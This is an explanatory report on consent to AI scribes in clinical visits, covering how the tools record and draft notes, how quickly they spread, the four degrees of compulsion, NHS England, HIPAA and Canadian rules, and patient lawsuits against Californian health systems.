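# Consent to AI Scribes in Medical Visits When Patients and Clinicians Cannot Easily Refuse

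## How ambient scribes work and how they become hard to refuse

An ambient scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from the conversation during a medical visit. A phone records the doctor and patient, and a structured note usually appears on the doctor's screen within seconds of the end of the appointment, for the doctor to correct and sign. The tool is called "ambient" because it runs in the background, without anyone dictating to it or typing.

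Ambient scribes appeal to clinicians because record-keeping takes up so much of their time. For every hour that physicians spend with patients, they spend nearly two more on the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). One physician in five works on the record for eight or more hours a week outside normal hours. According to *AI scribes*, OntarioMD's guide for doctors in the Canadian province, primary care physicians there spend 19 hours a week, or 40% of their working time, on administrative work. Older remedies helped only some physicians, because human scribes cost too much for most clinics and dictation software leaves the doctor with a block of text to rework. An ambient scribe picks out the clinically relevant content and puts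 it into the right fields of the record.

To do this, the software has to record a conversation that both people expect to stay private. A company the patient has probably never dealt with processes the recording, and the note stays in the patient's chart. Clinicians commonly ask permission first. But as the scribe becomes the normal way to document care, saying no gets harder, both for the patient who needs the appointment and for the clinician whose workday is planned around the tool. People disagree about what consent health systems owe each of them, and much of the disagreement depends on how the software works and how it comes into use in medical visits.

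### One visit, from microphone to record

In November 2025, Jeannine Urban went for a checkup at a Penn Internal Medicine practice in Media, Pennsylvania, where her doctor, Dina Capalongo, used an AI scribe. At the end of the 30-minute visit, Capalongo showed Urban a summary with sections for her medical history, the examination findings, and a plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes the visit. The steps that produce such a summary are much the same in other clinics.

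First, the patient typically gives verbal permission and the clinician starts recording with an app on a phone. The recording itself changes the visit. A microphone picks up only sound, so Capalongo now has to say aloud what she does and finds during a physical exam. When she listens to the artery under a patient's jaw with her stethoscope, she might say that she hears no "bruit", a murmur that can point to narrowed arteries. Some patients enjoy the commentary, but Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon and the chief health informatics officer at Fairview Health Services in Minneapolis, thinks it can frighten people during an uncomfortable exam, so she adds those findings after the visit.

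A speech recognition model then converts the sound into a transcript. It chooses the most probable words for each stretch of audio and tries to distinguish the speakers. Mistakes in the transcript, such as the wrong drug name, pass to the next program.

That next program is a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely words. It receives the transcript and instructions about the form of the note. Its main task is to select what to include, because half an hour of talk may run to four thousand words and the note has to be far shorter. The model leaves out small talk but keeps, for example, a passing mention of a relative's recent cancer diagnosis. The scribe at Cleveland Clinic, a large non-profit hospital system in the United States, also adjusts to the specialty that the physician enters at the start. For a sleep medicine appointment, it may look for bedtime habits, according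 to Business Insider's *Cleveland Clinic Doctors Are Embracing Ambient AI Scribes* (2026).

The scribe produces a draft note, which can be wrong in two main ways. It can contain hallucinations, meaning content that nobody said and nothing in the visit supports. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, gave KFF Health News the example of a note recording a plan to refer the patient to a neurologist when the doctor had said no such thing. The draft can also leave out clinically relevant content. These omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to remember what is missing.

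The clinician reviews the scribe's draft, edits it and signs it. Signing makes the note part of the medical record and makes the clinician responsible for it. When Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced its rollout, it said that clinicians must read each note in full and confirm that it is accurate and complete before signing. In Ontario, by contrast, guidance told doctors to check the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that they did not have to attest through a sign-off feature in the software that they had done so. Some products make checking easier. For example, the scribe company Abridge links details in the note to the transcript so that readers can compare the two.

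The health system and its contract with the vendor determine what happens to the audio and transcript after that. Eric Boose, the family physician who led Cleveland Clinic's pilot, told Business Insider that patients worry mainly about this. The clinic keeps recordings for about 30 days, after which they are "de-identified and unretrievable". De-identifying a recording is different from deleting it, because it removes the details that tie the data to a person but may leave the rest in existence. American health privacy law places far fewer limits on de-identified data, and KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* warns that companies may use data from a visit to improve their software without informing the patient. Short retention also makes it harder for patients to dispute what the note says, because once the recording is gone they have only their memory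 to rely on.

The note itself can also be used outside the visit. The Peterson Health Technology Institute lists possible uses of a scribe's output that include referrals, laboratory orders, requests for insurers' approval, billing codes and matching patients to clinical trials. A referral is part of the patient's own care, but uses that are not, such as training a vendor's models or rating a doctor's performance, are usually called secondary uses. A patient who agrees to a scribe for note-taking may not know that any of these uses are possible.

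### How quickly the scribe became ordinary

In March 2025 the Peterson Health Technology Institute counted about 60 scribe products in use in the United States. It knew of no other recent health technology that had spread so fast without a regulation requiring it. By early 2026, health technology experts estimated that a third of American providers had access to a scribe. Kaiser Permanente alone supplies its scribe to more than 25,000 doctors, advanced practice providers and pharmacists.

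In the best-documented rollouts, fewer clinicians used the scribe than had access to it. Vanderbilt's academic health system made a scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians in its clinics and emergency departments on 15 January 2025. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,223 clinicians had used it by 31 March and that it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. About half of those with access had therefore not used it after eleven weeks. In a survey of users, 90.9% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe, but only 209 people, or 22.1% of those surveyed, replied. These figures cover the first months after launch, so they are weak evidence of how Vanderbilt clinicians use the scribe in late 2026.

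Cleveland Clinic moved faster. It tested five products with about 250 physicians during 2024, chose one made by Ambience Healthcare, and began the rollout in spring 2025. Within 15 weeks, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Less Typing, More Talking*, more than 4,000 of 6,000 eligible clinicians were actively using it, and those users used it for 76% of their scheduled office visits. By June 2026 a spokesperson estimated that it had 5,000 users. That estimate covers the whole health system, so it can't be divided by the original 6,000 to get an adoption rate. In August 2026 MedCity News' *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows* reported a new paper linking the rollout to clinician satisfaction and retention, which gives any hospital that struggles to keep doctors a reason to expand its use of scribes.

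Ontario's government instead launched a programme in spring 2025 that lets clinicians buy scribes at a discount from a list of 20 approved vendors (Supply Ontario, *Ontario AI Scribe Program*, 2026). Health organisations may still buy from companies that are not on the list. User counts are easier to find for Canada as a whole, where a separate national programme paid for one-year licences. Canada Health Infoway (2026), the federally funded agency that runs the national programme, enrolled 12,019 primary care clinicians between June 2025 and February 2026. By the end of that period, more than 7,400 were using a scribe at least ten times a month, the programme's threshold for an active user, and monthly visits with a scribe had grown from about 244,000 to 1.22 million. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a policy meeting in June, reports that the programme had supported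 more than 11.5 million encounters by the summer of 2026.

The evidence for Australian general practice is weaker. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, writes that visits to a new doctor, physiotherapist or specialist often begin with the question "Do you mind if I use AI?" Mitchell (2026), in *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load*, reported in July on a survey by the scribe company Heidi in which 86% of 772 Australian clinicians used AI daily or several times a week, and 85% said they did so without formal guidance. These results come from a vendor, cover every kind of clinician and count any use of AI, so they don't show how many general practitioners use scribes. Public institutions are also buying scribes. In November 2026 Canberra Health Services selected a locally built scribe that records with patient consent, for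 use in primary care, emergency departments, specialist clinics and allied health, according to MacAndrew (2026) in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe*.

### Four degrees of compulsion

These figures don't measure how free anyone was to decline. If every doctor in a clinic uses a scribe, they may all like using it, or the clinic may have made it impractical to work without one. This section separates four arrangements, from the easiest to refuse to the hardest.

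- Offered: a person may take up the scribe or leave it. Cleveland Clinic let its outpatient clinicians try the software and did not require them to use it.
- On by default: the scribe runs unless someone objects, an arrangement also known as opt-out. The same Cleveland Clinic announcement promised patients notice before the tool was used and a chance to opt out.
- Condition of care: a patient who declines the scribe does not get the appointment. A participant in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient after the patient asked for no scribe.
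- Condition of employment: a clinician must use the scribe to keep a post or meet its targets. A hospital contract that listed scribe use among a doctor's duties would be an example.

The Canadian case under "condition of care" is a second-hand anecdote, and C.D. Howe Institute gives neither the place nor the reason. The example under "condition of employment" is invented. A news search in late 2026 found no employer with a published rule requiring clinicians to use a scribe. This is weak evidence, since hospitals seldom publish their internal policies, but other sources are consistent with it. Cleveland Clinic and Ontario both describe use as optional, and Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, describes compulsory scribes as still to come. KFF Health News reports that many experts expect scribes to become a "minimum requirement" for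 incoming clinicians, which in context seems to mean that recruits will demand them from employers.

Even without a rule requiring a scribe, a clinician can have very little choice about using one. The simplest way this can happen is through the appointment schedule. Cleveland Clinic's scribe cut the time spent writing and reviewing notes by an average of two minutes per appointment and 14 minutes per day. If a manager treats that time as spare capacity and adds one 15-minute appointment to everyone's day, clinicians with the scribe work about as long as before. A colleague without it falls 15 minutes behind each day, plus the time it takes to write up the extra visit by hand, which adds up to well over an hour of unpaid evening work each week.

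The example is hypothetical, but the Peterson Health Technology Institute did find health systems eager to use the time saved to see more patients. In the Canadian programme, roughly three-quarters of clinicians reported saving time, and about a fifth of that group used it to see or take on more patients. A doctor loses nothing by making that decision for their own practice, but when an employer makes it for everyone, it also applies to clinicians who would rather type.

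Targets can work in the same way, even if they never mention a scribe. Among clinicians in the Canadian evaluation, the share of notes completed on the day of the visit rose from 55.9% before the scribe to nearly 75% after six months. A manager who saw those numbers might reasonably set 75% as the clinic's standard, and clinicians still completing notes at the earlier rate would fall well short. Usage statistics carry a similar risk. Canada Health Infoway tracked active use to run and evaluate its programme, but a department head who saw the same count on a dashboard could easily treat it as a measure of who is cooperating.

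Defaults also matter because people tend to leave settings alone. Pennic reported in *How athenaOne's Native Ambient AI Saves Two Workdays Monthly Per Clinician* (August 2026) that the software company athenahealth was building a scribe into its record system across its network. Epic, the largest supplier of health records in the United States, has also developed one. Someone has to decide to open a separate app, but a scribe that comes with the record system could be set to start with every visit. A person who does not want it would then have to turn it off many times a day.

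These pressures all affect the manual route, meaning the staff, time and workflow that let a clinician document a visit without the AI scribe. Most health systems never employed human scribes on a large scale, so for most clinicians the manual route is little more than their own time, and an employer can eliminate it by filling their schedules with appointments.

### What consent consists of

Medical ethics usually breaks informed consent into four elements. Disclosure means the person seeking consent provides the facts relevant to the decision. Comprehension means the person asked understands them. Voluntary choice requires that the person asked could refuse without coercion or a penalty so heavy that refusal is not a realistic option. Authorisation means giving permission.

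Asking "Do you mind if I use AI?" is a reasonably good way to seek authorisation, since it invites an answer, but it is poor disclosure. It does not mention a recording, a company or a storage period, and a patient could think the doctor plans to look something up. Cleveland Clinic gives patients a flyer that explains the tool, which helps if they read it. Sometimes, though, the clinician may not have the facts to pass on. Darius Tahir, who covers health technology for KFF Health News, cautioned that patients who ask how a health system uses their data may not get a clear answer. Even a good flyer cannot make the choice voluntary, because that depends on what happens to patients who say no.

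Health systems also differ in how they get agreement. Notice means telling people that the tool is in use without asking for a decision, for instance on a waiting-room poster. Implied consent is agreement that the clinic infers when a person who has had notice goes along with the visit. Express consent is spoken or written agreement given before the recording starts. The approach can change within one institution. In its February 2025 announcement, Cleveland Clinic described notifying patients and letting them opt out, but in its later account of the rollout it said that patients must give verbal consent. Boose explained there that no formal government regulations required a patient's sign-off, but "we felt like our patients should be a partner in this project". Laws on recording conversations vary by US state, so a practice that is lawful in one clinic may be unlawful in another state.

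Notice, implied consent and express consent differ mainly in how clearly a person gives permission, which is separate from how free the person was to refuse. A practice that turns away everyone who declines the scribe can still collect a signed form recording express consent from every patient it sees, while a clinic that only puts up a poster might willingly switch the scribe off for anyone who asks. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about which of the two treats its patients better.

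### Why two people's consent is in question

An ambient scribe records both the patient and the clinician. Discussion of scribes tends to focus on patients, with good reason. They disclose intimate facts about their bodies and lives because they need care, and they usually know less than anyone else involved about where the recording goes. The recording also captures how the clinician explains a diagnosis, what the clinician forgets to ask and how long each part of the visit takes. Clinicians have to say aloud findings that they once wrote silently in the chart, and they have to sign a note that the AI wrote.

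It is debatable whether clinicians are entitled to informed consent in the full medical sense. Employers routinely require staff to use software, such as a new scheduling system, without asking for their consent. Unlike a scheduling system, a scribe records clinicians continuously and drafts statements for which they are professionally responsible. These differences may justify a right to refuse, or only a right to proper training and enough time to check the notes.

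Patients and clinicians cannot consent to being recorded on each other's behalf, and a hospital's contract with a vendor does not establish the patient's consent. But the patient's and clinician's freedom to refuse is linked, because the clinician has to write the note if the patient says no. KFF Health News tells patients that a practitioner whose patient declines will likely go back to taking notes on a computer. This is realistic when a clinic has some spare time in its schedule, but if the schedule already assumes that a scribe will be used, the doctor has to find time to write the note. The doctor may end up pressing the patient to agree, or sending the patient elsewhere, without having chosen the arrangement.

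## The view that notice and a right to object are enough

Some health authorities and hospitals hold that a clinic can use a scribe without asking patients for permission, as long as it tells them about the recording and switches it off for anyone who objects. On this view, the clinic may treat patients who do not object as having given implied consent. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) compared 74 official documents from governments, regulators and health systems and found that calls for transparency were common but rules on consent were uneven. Only 13 of the documents dealt with scribes directly, and the others covered matters such as privacy and medical devices.

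### The case for not asking

Clinicians have long kept records without asking patients for permission. A doctor who hears that a patient has chest pain writes it down, because safe treatment depends on the record and the patient expects one to be kept. People who hold this view see an ambient scribe as a new way to write that record, which the clinician still checks and signs.

The scribe also benefits the patient in the room. Eric Boose, the Cleveland Clinic family physician, told KFF Health News that when he sees patients with the scribe running, he can "just focus on them and listen" instead of typing. The note goes into the patient's chart, where it helps whoever treats them next.

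Asking about every routine tool would take time and could distract patients from decisions that matter more. In the focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried that mandatory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add administrative work. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. Patient advocates mostly wanted clinicians to tell patients about AI at the point of care.

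The suture comparison works for only part of what a scribe does, because a suture doesn't record anyone. A doctor's pen doesn't either, since it captures only what the doctor decides to write. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have no clear right to choose the tools a clinician thinks with, but have a stronger claim when a tool sends their health information to an outside company.

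People who hold this view also argue that asking patients for consent can mislead them, because it implies that their answer will change something. CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools*, written for community health centres in New York, cautions against seeking consent if a centre can't make sure that the scribe stays off for patients who refuse. On this view, a plain notice is then more honest than a request for consent.

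### What NHS England requires

NHS England, which oversees the English health service, sets out a detailed official version of this view in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. It issued this guidance in March 2026 and has since revised it. Under the guidance, clinicians do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's individual care, but they must tell the patient at the start of the session because scribes are new and patients may not know about them.

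NHS England offers a sample explanation of about 120 words, which a clinician could read aloud in under a minute. In it, the clinician says that the tool will record the conversation and draft notes, that it makes no decisions about care, and that the clinician will check the notes and then delete the recording. The sample does not mention that the patient can say no. Organisations must make patients aware of their right to object, but they may do that in writing, so a patient could hear the whole explanation and still not know that they can refuse.

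If a patient objects, the clinician should explain how this might affect the visit. For example, there may be less time to talk, or the notes may be less structured. The clinician can try to resolve the patient's concerns but must respect a continuing objection. NHS England also tells organisations to choose software that can stop processing a patient's data after an objection, and to make sure clinicians are prepared to write their own summaries.

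The guidance limits implied consent to individual care, and organisations should ensure that the supplier does not use patients' data for anything else. When a patient lacks the capacity to decide, the clinician must check whether someone else has legal authority to decide and whether the patient has objected in the past. If neither applies, the clinician must act in the patient's best interests.

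Posters and waiting-room screens can supplement the spoken notice but, for now, not replace it. NHS England expects that clinicians may eventually be able to use scribes without telling patients each time, if those patients already know about them.

### Why UK law can do without express consent

The use of an AI scribe in England has to comply with two bodies of law. The first is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), under which an organisation needs a lawful basis for handling personal data. Consent is one such basis, but NHS England says health organisations will most likely rely on "public task", which covers work they do as part of a public function. Handling health data requires a further legal condition, which the provision of health and care satisfies.

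The common law duty of confidentiality, which protects what patients tell their clinicians, requires the patient's agreement, but implied consent is enough when the information is used for the patient's own care.

The UK GDPR allows an organisation to override an objection if it has "compelling legitimate grounds", whereas under the duty of confidentiality a clinician cannot use the scribe once the patient dissents. Dissent applies only from that moment on, but a patient who speaks up halfway through the visit can still object under the UK GDPR to the storage and use of what the scribe has already recorded.

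The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not regard consent as better than the other lawful bases for processing personal data. Its *When is consent appropriate?* explains that if an organisation would process the data whatever the person answered, asking for consent offers only "the illusion of control". Consent is also a poor basis when the organisation has power over the person, as public authorities and employers often do.

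This reasoning fits the medical record better than the scribe. A hospital will keep a record of the visit whatever the patient wants, so asking permission for the record would mislead. But an NHS clinician has to switch the scribe off if the patient says no, so asking about the scribe would offer a real choice. The ICO's argument is a good reason for the NHS to choose public task as its legal basis, but it doesn't give clinicians a reason to avoid asking "Is that all right with you?"

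### How the United States replaced consent with notice

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the main American privacy rule for health care under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule lets doctors, hospitals and insurers use and share identifiable health information without the patient's consent for treatment, payment and "health care operations", a category that includes administration, legal work and quality improvement. Drafting a clinical note would ordinarily fall within these purposes, so HIPAA does not require a clinic to ask patients before using a scribe, although state recording laws may.

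HHS's original rule, issued in December 2000, required doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and others who treat patients directly to get written consent before using patients' information for these purposes. Patients would have signed once and could have withdrawn consent later, but a provider could have refused to treat a patient who did not sign.

HHS dropped the consent requirement in August 2002, before most providers had to comply with it. Its *Standards for Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2002) gives the reasons. A pharmacist could not have filled a new customer's prescription until the customer came in to sign a consent form. A hospital could not have used a referring doctor's information to schedule surgery before seeing the patient, and cancer specialists could not have started planning treatment. Providers would have had to track withdrawn consents. Some providers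 who are legally required to treat patients would have had to ask for consent even though they could use the information if the patient refused.

HHS also pointed to California, where state law already allowed such uses without consent. In a 1999 survey, Californians were no more worried about the confidentiality of their records than patients elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence that they accepted these uses, since many may not have known what the law allowed.

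Many commenters on the change wanted HHS to keep the consent requirement and fix the individual problems, for instance by treating a prescription as implied consent for the pharmacist. They argued that asking for consent respects patients' autonomy and gives providers a reason to explain the risks of sharing information. HHS replied that separate fixes would complicate the rule and might miss other problems.

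Ropes & Gray's *HHS Issues Final Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Regulations* (2002) explains that providers must give patients a privacy notice and make a good-faith effort to get written acknowledgement of it by the first day of service, except in emergencies. Patients may ask a provider to restrict how it uses their information, but the provider can refuse. This protects patients less than NHS England's rule that a clinician must stop using the scribe if the patient objects.

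The 2002 change is a weaker precedent for scribes than it first appears. Most of HHS's examples concern work that providers do before they meet the patient, whereas a scribe runs when the patient is in the room and the clinician can easily ask. HHS also called its rule a "floor", not a best-practice standard, and left stricter state laws and professional ethics in place. The change supports the claim that requiring written consent for every ordinary use of health information would obstruct care, but it does not establish that a short question about a recording would.

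### Notice on a poster or a form

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital network, uses ambient software to record conversations between patients and nurses, including in emergency rooms. The recording is opt-out, according to Cox (2026) in *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits*, an article for the news site 404 Media. A person who had taken their elderly father to the emergency room sent Cox a photograph of the notice there. In it, Mayo writes that it "would like to record interactions between you and your nurse" and advises patients to ask staff for more information. The wording resembles a request, but Mayo records the conversation unless someone objects.

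The relative happened to see the notice about halfway through the visit. It was the size of a sheet of printer paper and not close to the bed or the visitors' chairs. The father did not read it, and the relative did not raise it with staff because they were dealing with an emergency. Mayo did not respond to Cox's request for comment. One anonymous account doesn't show how many patients miss the notice, or whether nurses usually mention the recording too. But if the poster was the only notice this patient got, he had no real chance to object.

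The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) also allows posters, but combines them with a conversation. It suggests disclosing the scribe on posters, on registration forms or during booking. Organisations may document consent through a form, the terms and conditions of online booking, or a privacy notice with an opt-out. Some of these arrangements could amount to little more than notice, although the Commission calls them consent.

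The Commission also tells clinicians to discuss the scribe at the start of the consultation and give patients enough time to decide. If a patient withdraws consent, the clinician should stop the recording and delete the data and anything the scribe produced from it. This goes further than dissent does in England. For AI tools in general, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) leaves the type of consent largely to each organisation but requires explicit consent for secondary use. Organisations must also decide how to handle refusals, though the Commission does not say they must still see the patient.

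### When to tell and when to ask

In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues Char and Xu proposed a way to decide which AI tools patients should be told about. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that clinicians do not usually tell patients about older decision aids, such as automatic readers of heart tracings, but that American law requires them to disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. In one survey, 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. The question was about AI in general, so the result doesn't show how many would want a clinician to ask permission to use a scribe.

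The framework offers three options: ask the patient, tell the patient, or do neither. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists two considerations for choosing among them. One is the risk of physical harm, which depends on the tool, the severity of possible harm and the likelihood that errors will reach patients. The other is whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, by opting out or by changing their behaviour to serve their interests.

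A scribe does not choose treatments, but an error in its note could mislead the next clinician. A patient who knows about the scribe can also decline it, withhold a sensitive remark or read the note afterwards. It would therefore be hard to justify neither telling patients about the scribe nor asking for their consent. Mello's framework supports only part of the notice view. Under it, clinicians need not ask about every tool, but Mello does not treat scribes as too routine to ask about, since the presentation includes a sample consent for an ambient scribe.

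Under the framework, the case for asking patients is weaker when a clinic doesn't let them opt out, because they have less opportunity to act on the information. This is reasonable as advice about honest communication, and it matches the caution to New York's health centres, but it can't settle whether the clinic should have removed the choice.

### Patients who never see the notice

The main objection to this view is that many patients will not see the notice. A patient who has not read a poster does not give implied consent to anything on it by staying in a hospital bed. Patients who are in severe pain or cannot read the language are especially likely to miss it.

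Defenders can reply that this is a problem with posters, and that spoken notice solves it. They can add that signed consent is often no better. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes the forms that patients sign on arrival as so long and complex that few people read or understand them. A patient who doesn't sign must go without care at that clinic. A clinician who explains the scribe in a minute probably informs patients better than another page of forms would.

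The argument about time is a good reply to people who want more paperwork, but it is much less convincing against a spoken question, because asking whether the patient minds takes only a few seconds once the clinician has explained the scribe. The answer also gives the clinician some evidence that the patient was listening. Silence is harder to interpret, because the patient may agree, may not have followed the explanation, or may not know that refusing is allowed. Defenders could fix part of this by adding "Tell me if you'd rather I didn't use it" to the notice. The remaining disagreement would be about whether silence should count as a yes.

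The problem could return if clinicians stop giving spoken notice as scribes become familiar. A clinic would need to know which patients already understood the recording, and people who rarely see a doctor are among the least likely to understand it. Even patients who hear the notice depend on the clinic to make objecting practical. Atiku recommends that future guidance provide resources for handling refusals. NHS England asks organisations to prepare clinicians to write their own notes, but does not require organisations to schedule time for this.

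## The view that every recording needs express consent

Other regulators, and some privacy lawyers and ethicists, hold that a clinician should ask before starting a scribe and record only if the patient says yes. Their claim is about recording private conversations, which most people would expect to be asked about anywhere else, so they can accept that a surgeon doesn't need permission to use a particular type of suture.

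### Why a recording differs from a note

A doctor writing a note selects what to include from the conversation. If a patient explains that she sleeps badly because of her son's arrest, the doctor may write only "poor sleep, family stress". A recording includes what she said about the arrest, her son's name and the way her voice changed when she mentioned the arrest. It also picks up anyone else in the room. She can ask the doctor to leave a remark out of the note, but the scribe will already have recorded it.

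A voice is also harder to make anonymous than a page of text. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (*AMA Journal of Ethics*, 2025), Gerke and Simon explain that a hospital may need special software to alter the patient's voice before it can treat a recording as de-identified. The hospital could instead destroy the audio and keep a de-identified transcript, but if nobody had checked the transcript first, doctors could correct it only from memory. Atiku compared official documents and found that patient leaflets stressed secure processing, while privacy regulators also addressed whether a voice can identify the speaker.

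Scribes also commonly send "highly sensitive" conversations to an outside vendor, according to *AI Scribes in your practice*, which Paauwe and Wagoner (2025) wrote for Alberta's privacy commissioner. Doctors in Alberta must submit a privacy assessment to the commissioner before using a scribe. Paauwe and Wagoner add that the commissioner's office had not reviewed any of the products in Canada's national scribe programme, so a publicly funded licence did not mean that Alberta's regulator had checked the software.

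Patients also can't foresee every later use. In *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, British Columbia's privacy commissioner (BC OIPC) warns organisations about "function creep", in which a tool gains new capabilities after people have agreed to the old ones. Each new use may need fresh consent. The purpose patients agreed to matters too. Gerke and Simon describe an American case in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms that let him record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to buy long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act.

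Asking patients for consent does not prevent every misuse of a recording. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks* describes an Ontario hospital that reported a privacy breach in December 2024, after a former physician's scribe joined and recorded an online meeting of liver specialists. The hospital needed better control over who and what could enter its meetings. The incident supports the claim that recording tools create new risks, but it is weak evidence that asking each patient for consent would reduce them.

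### What regulators require

The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta, which regulates the province's doctors, answers the notice view most directly. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025, last revised March 2026) advises against implied consent because it leaves no reliable way to document that the patient knew about the AI, understood it or agreed to it. It says doctors should get spoken or written consent and note it in the chart. At a minimum, they should explain the tool's purpose, its possible risks and benefits, and how they will protect the patient's privacy.

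The document is advice and does not set a standard of practice, although it says that doctors "must" obtain informed consent. It also tells doctors to inform patients that they may decline "when feasible", and to explain when declining isn't feasible. A doctor could therefore follow much of the advice while using a scribe that the patient cannot refuse.

According to the law firm BLG (2026), Alberta's health privacy statute requires written consent when a clinic collects health information with a device that the patient may not be able to see. A clinic might avoid the requirement by recording with a phone in plain view on the desk. But patients who see the phone may still not know that it is recording, since it looks the same either way.

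In a checklist that Atiku quotes, Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner goes further, calling for "express written consent" before a clinic uses a scribe and asking whether staff are available to take notes by hand if a patient refuses. The Medical Council of New Zealand requires informed consent when AI records a consultation, which Atiku reads as covering scribes. Ahpra, which registers health practitioners in Australia, also expects them to get informed consent before a scribe records a patient.

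In British Columbia, a clinic must have express consent, spoken or written, before it first uses the scribe (BC OIPC, 2026). The guidance, released in January with a checklist for organisations, also describes getting employees' consent as best practice. Few of the other rules mention clinicians and staff. In Ontario, *The rise of AI scribes*, a summary by the law firm Aird & Berlis, lists express consent among the best practices for clinicians and advises them to document it.

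The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) is the most practical of these documents, though it comes from a publicly funded support centre and is not a regulator's rule. It tells clinicians to get explicit spoken consent at every visit from everyone in the room or on the call, not to rely on signs alone, and to stop recording immediately if someone withdraws consent.

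The guide recommends spoken consent over a signed form, while Saskatchewan requires written consent. A signature is easier to produce in a dispute, but a patient who signs at registration does not yet know what the visit will cover. Someone willing to have a talk about a sore knee recorded may feel differently about a miscarriage. If a clinic has to choose, asking at each visit protects the patient better than a form signed once, but it can also do both. Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, in *The San Diego Union-Tribune*, reports that UC San Diego Health asks for written consent every year and spoken consent at every visit. Rady Children's and Kaiser also ask for consent. Their practice weakens the argument that asking is impractical for a large health system.

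### American recording laws

In much of the United States, one participant in a conversation may record it without telling the others, and a clinician who turns on a scribe can be that participant. Other states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree. *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, counts 11 such states. Other counts differ, partly because some states have separate rules for phone calls and face-to-face conversations.

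In an all-party consent state, the patient's agreement is not enough. A husband who comes to the appointment must also agree, as must an interpreter on the phone. These state laws apply separately from HIPAA, so a clinician who complies with HIPAA may still violate them. Gerke and Simon warn that a health system that records without adequate consent could face criminal charges or civil claims.

These laws deal with eavesdropping in general, so they do not specify what a clinician should say about AI, vendors or storage. Gerke and Simon think the legal doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't fill this gap. It typically covers the risks of a treatment or procedure, and a scribe that only documents the visit is neither. A California law requires providers to disclose the use of generative AI in some messages to patients about their health, but not when a clinician has reviewed the message.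 An American doctor may therefore have a legal duty to ask permission to record but no general legal duty to explain what the patient is agreeing to. Gerke and Simon argue that the ethical duty is broader, and they worry that doctors who don't have to explain the risks have less reason to learn about them.

Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, licensed therapists may use AI support in a recorded or transcribed session only if they tell the client in writing about the tool and its purpose, and the client agrees in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement. In June 2026, CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* reported that mental health professionals at Kaiser in California had called for more safeguards on a tool that records appointments. The difference between a note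 and a recording is largest in therapy, because the therapist may write a few lines about an hour of intimate talk.

### What patients allege in court

Several groups of patients have sued health systems over scribes made by Abridge. News and law-firm accounts of these cases report allegations and some denials, but none reports that a court has found the allegations true.

In the first of these cases, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego County Superior Court in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Saucedo says that a Sharp clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent and that he found out when he read his notes. He seeks damages and changes to his medical records, and wants to represent other patients in a class action.

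The most serious allegation is that charts stated that patients "were advised" and "consented" when they had not, according to *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Fisher Phillips. If this is true, the charts contained false evidence of consent, which is worse than not mentioning consent at all. A template that adds the same sentence to every note could produce this result without anyone intending to deceive. The California Telehealth Resource Center suggests a standard phrase for documenting consent, which is useful after a real conversation, but clinicians could just as easily paste it into a note without having one.

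The complaint also faults Sharp for giving no on-screen or audible sign that it was recording. Sharp allegedly told the patient that the vendor kept audio for about 30 days and could not delete it immediately.

On 7 April 2026, patients filed a similar suit in federal court against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The three plaintiffs say they had no clear notice of the recording. HIPAA Journal reports that their claims include intrusion upon seclusion, a form of invasion of privacy, and that the scribe sends the audio to an external server for processing.

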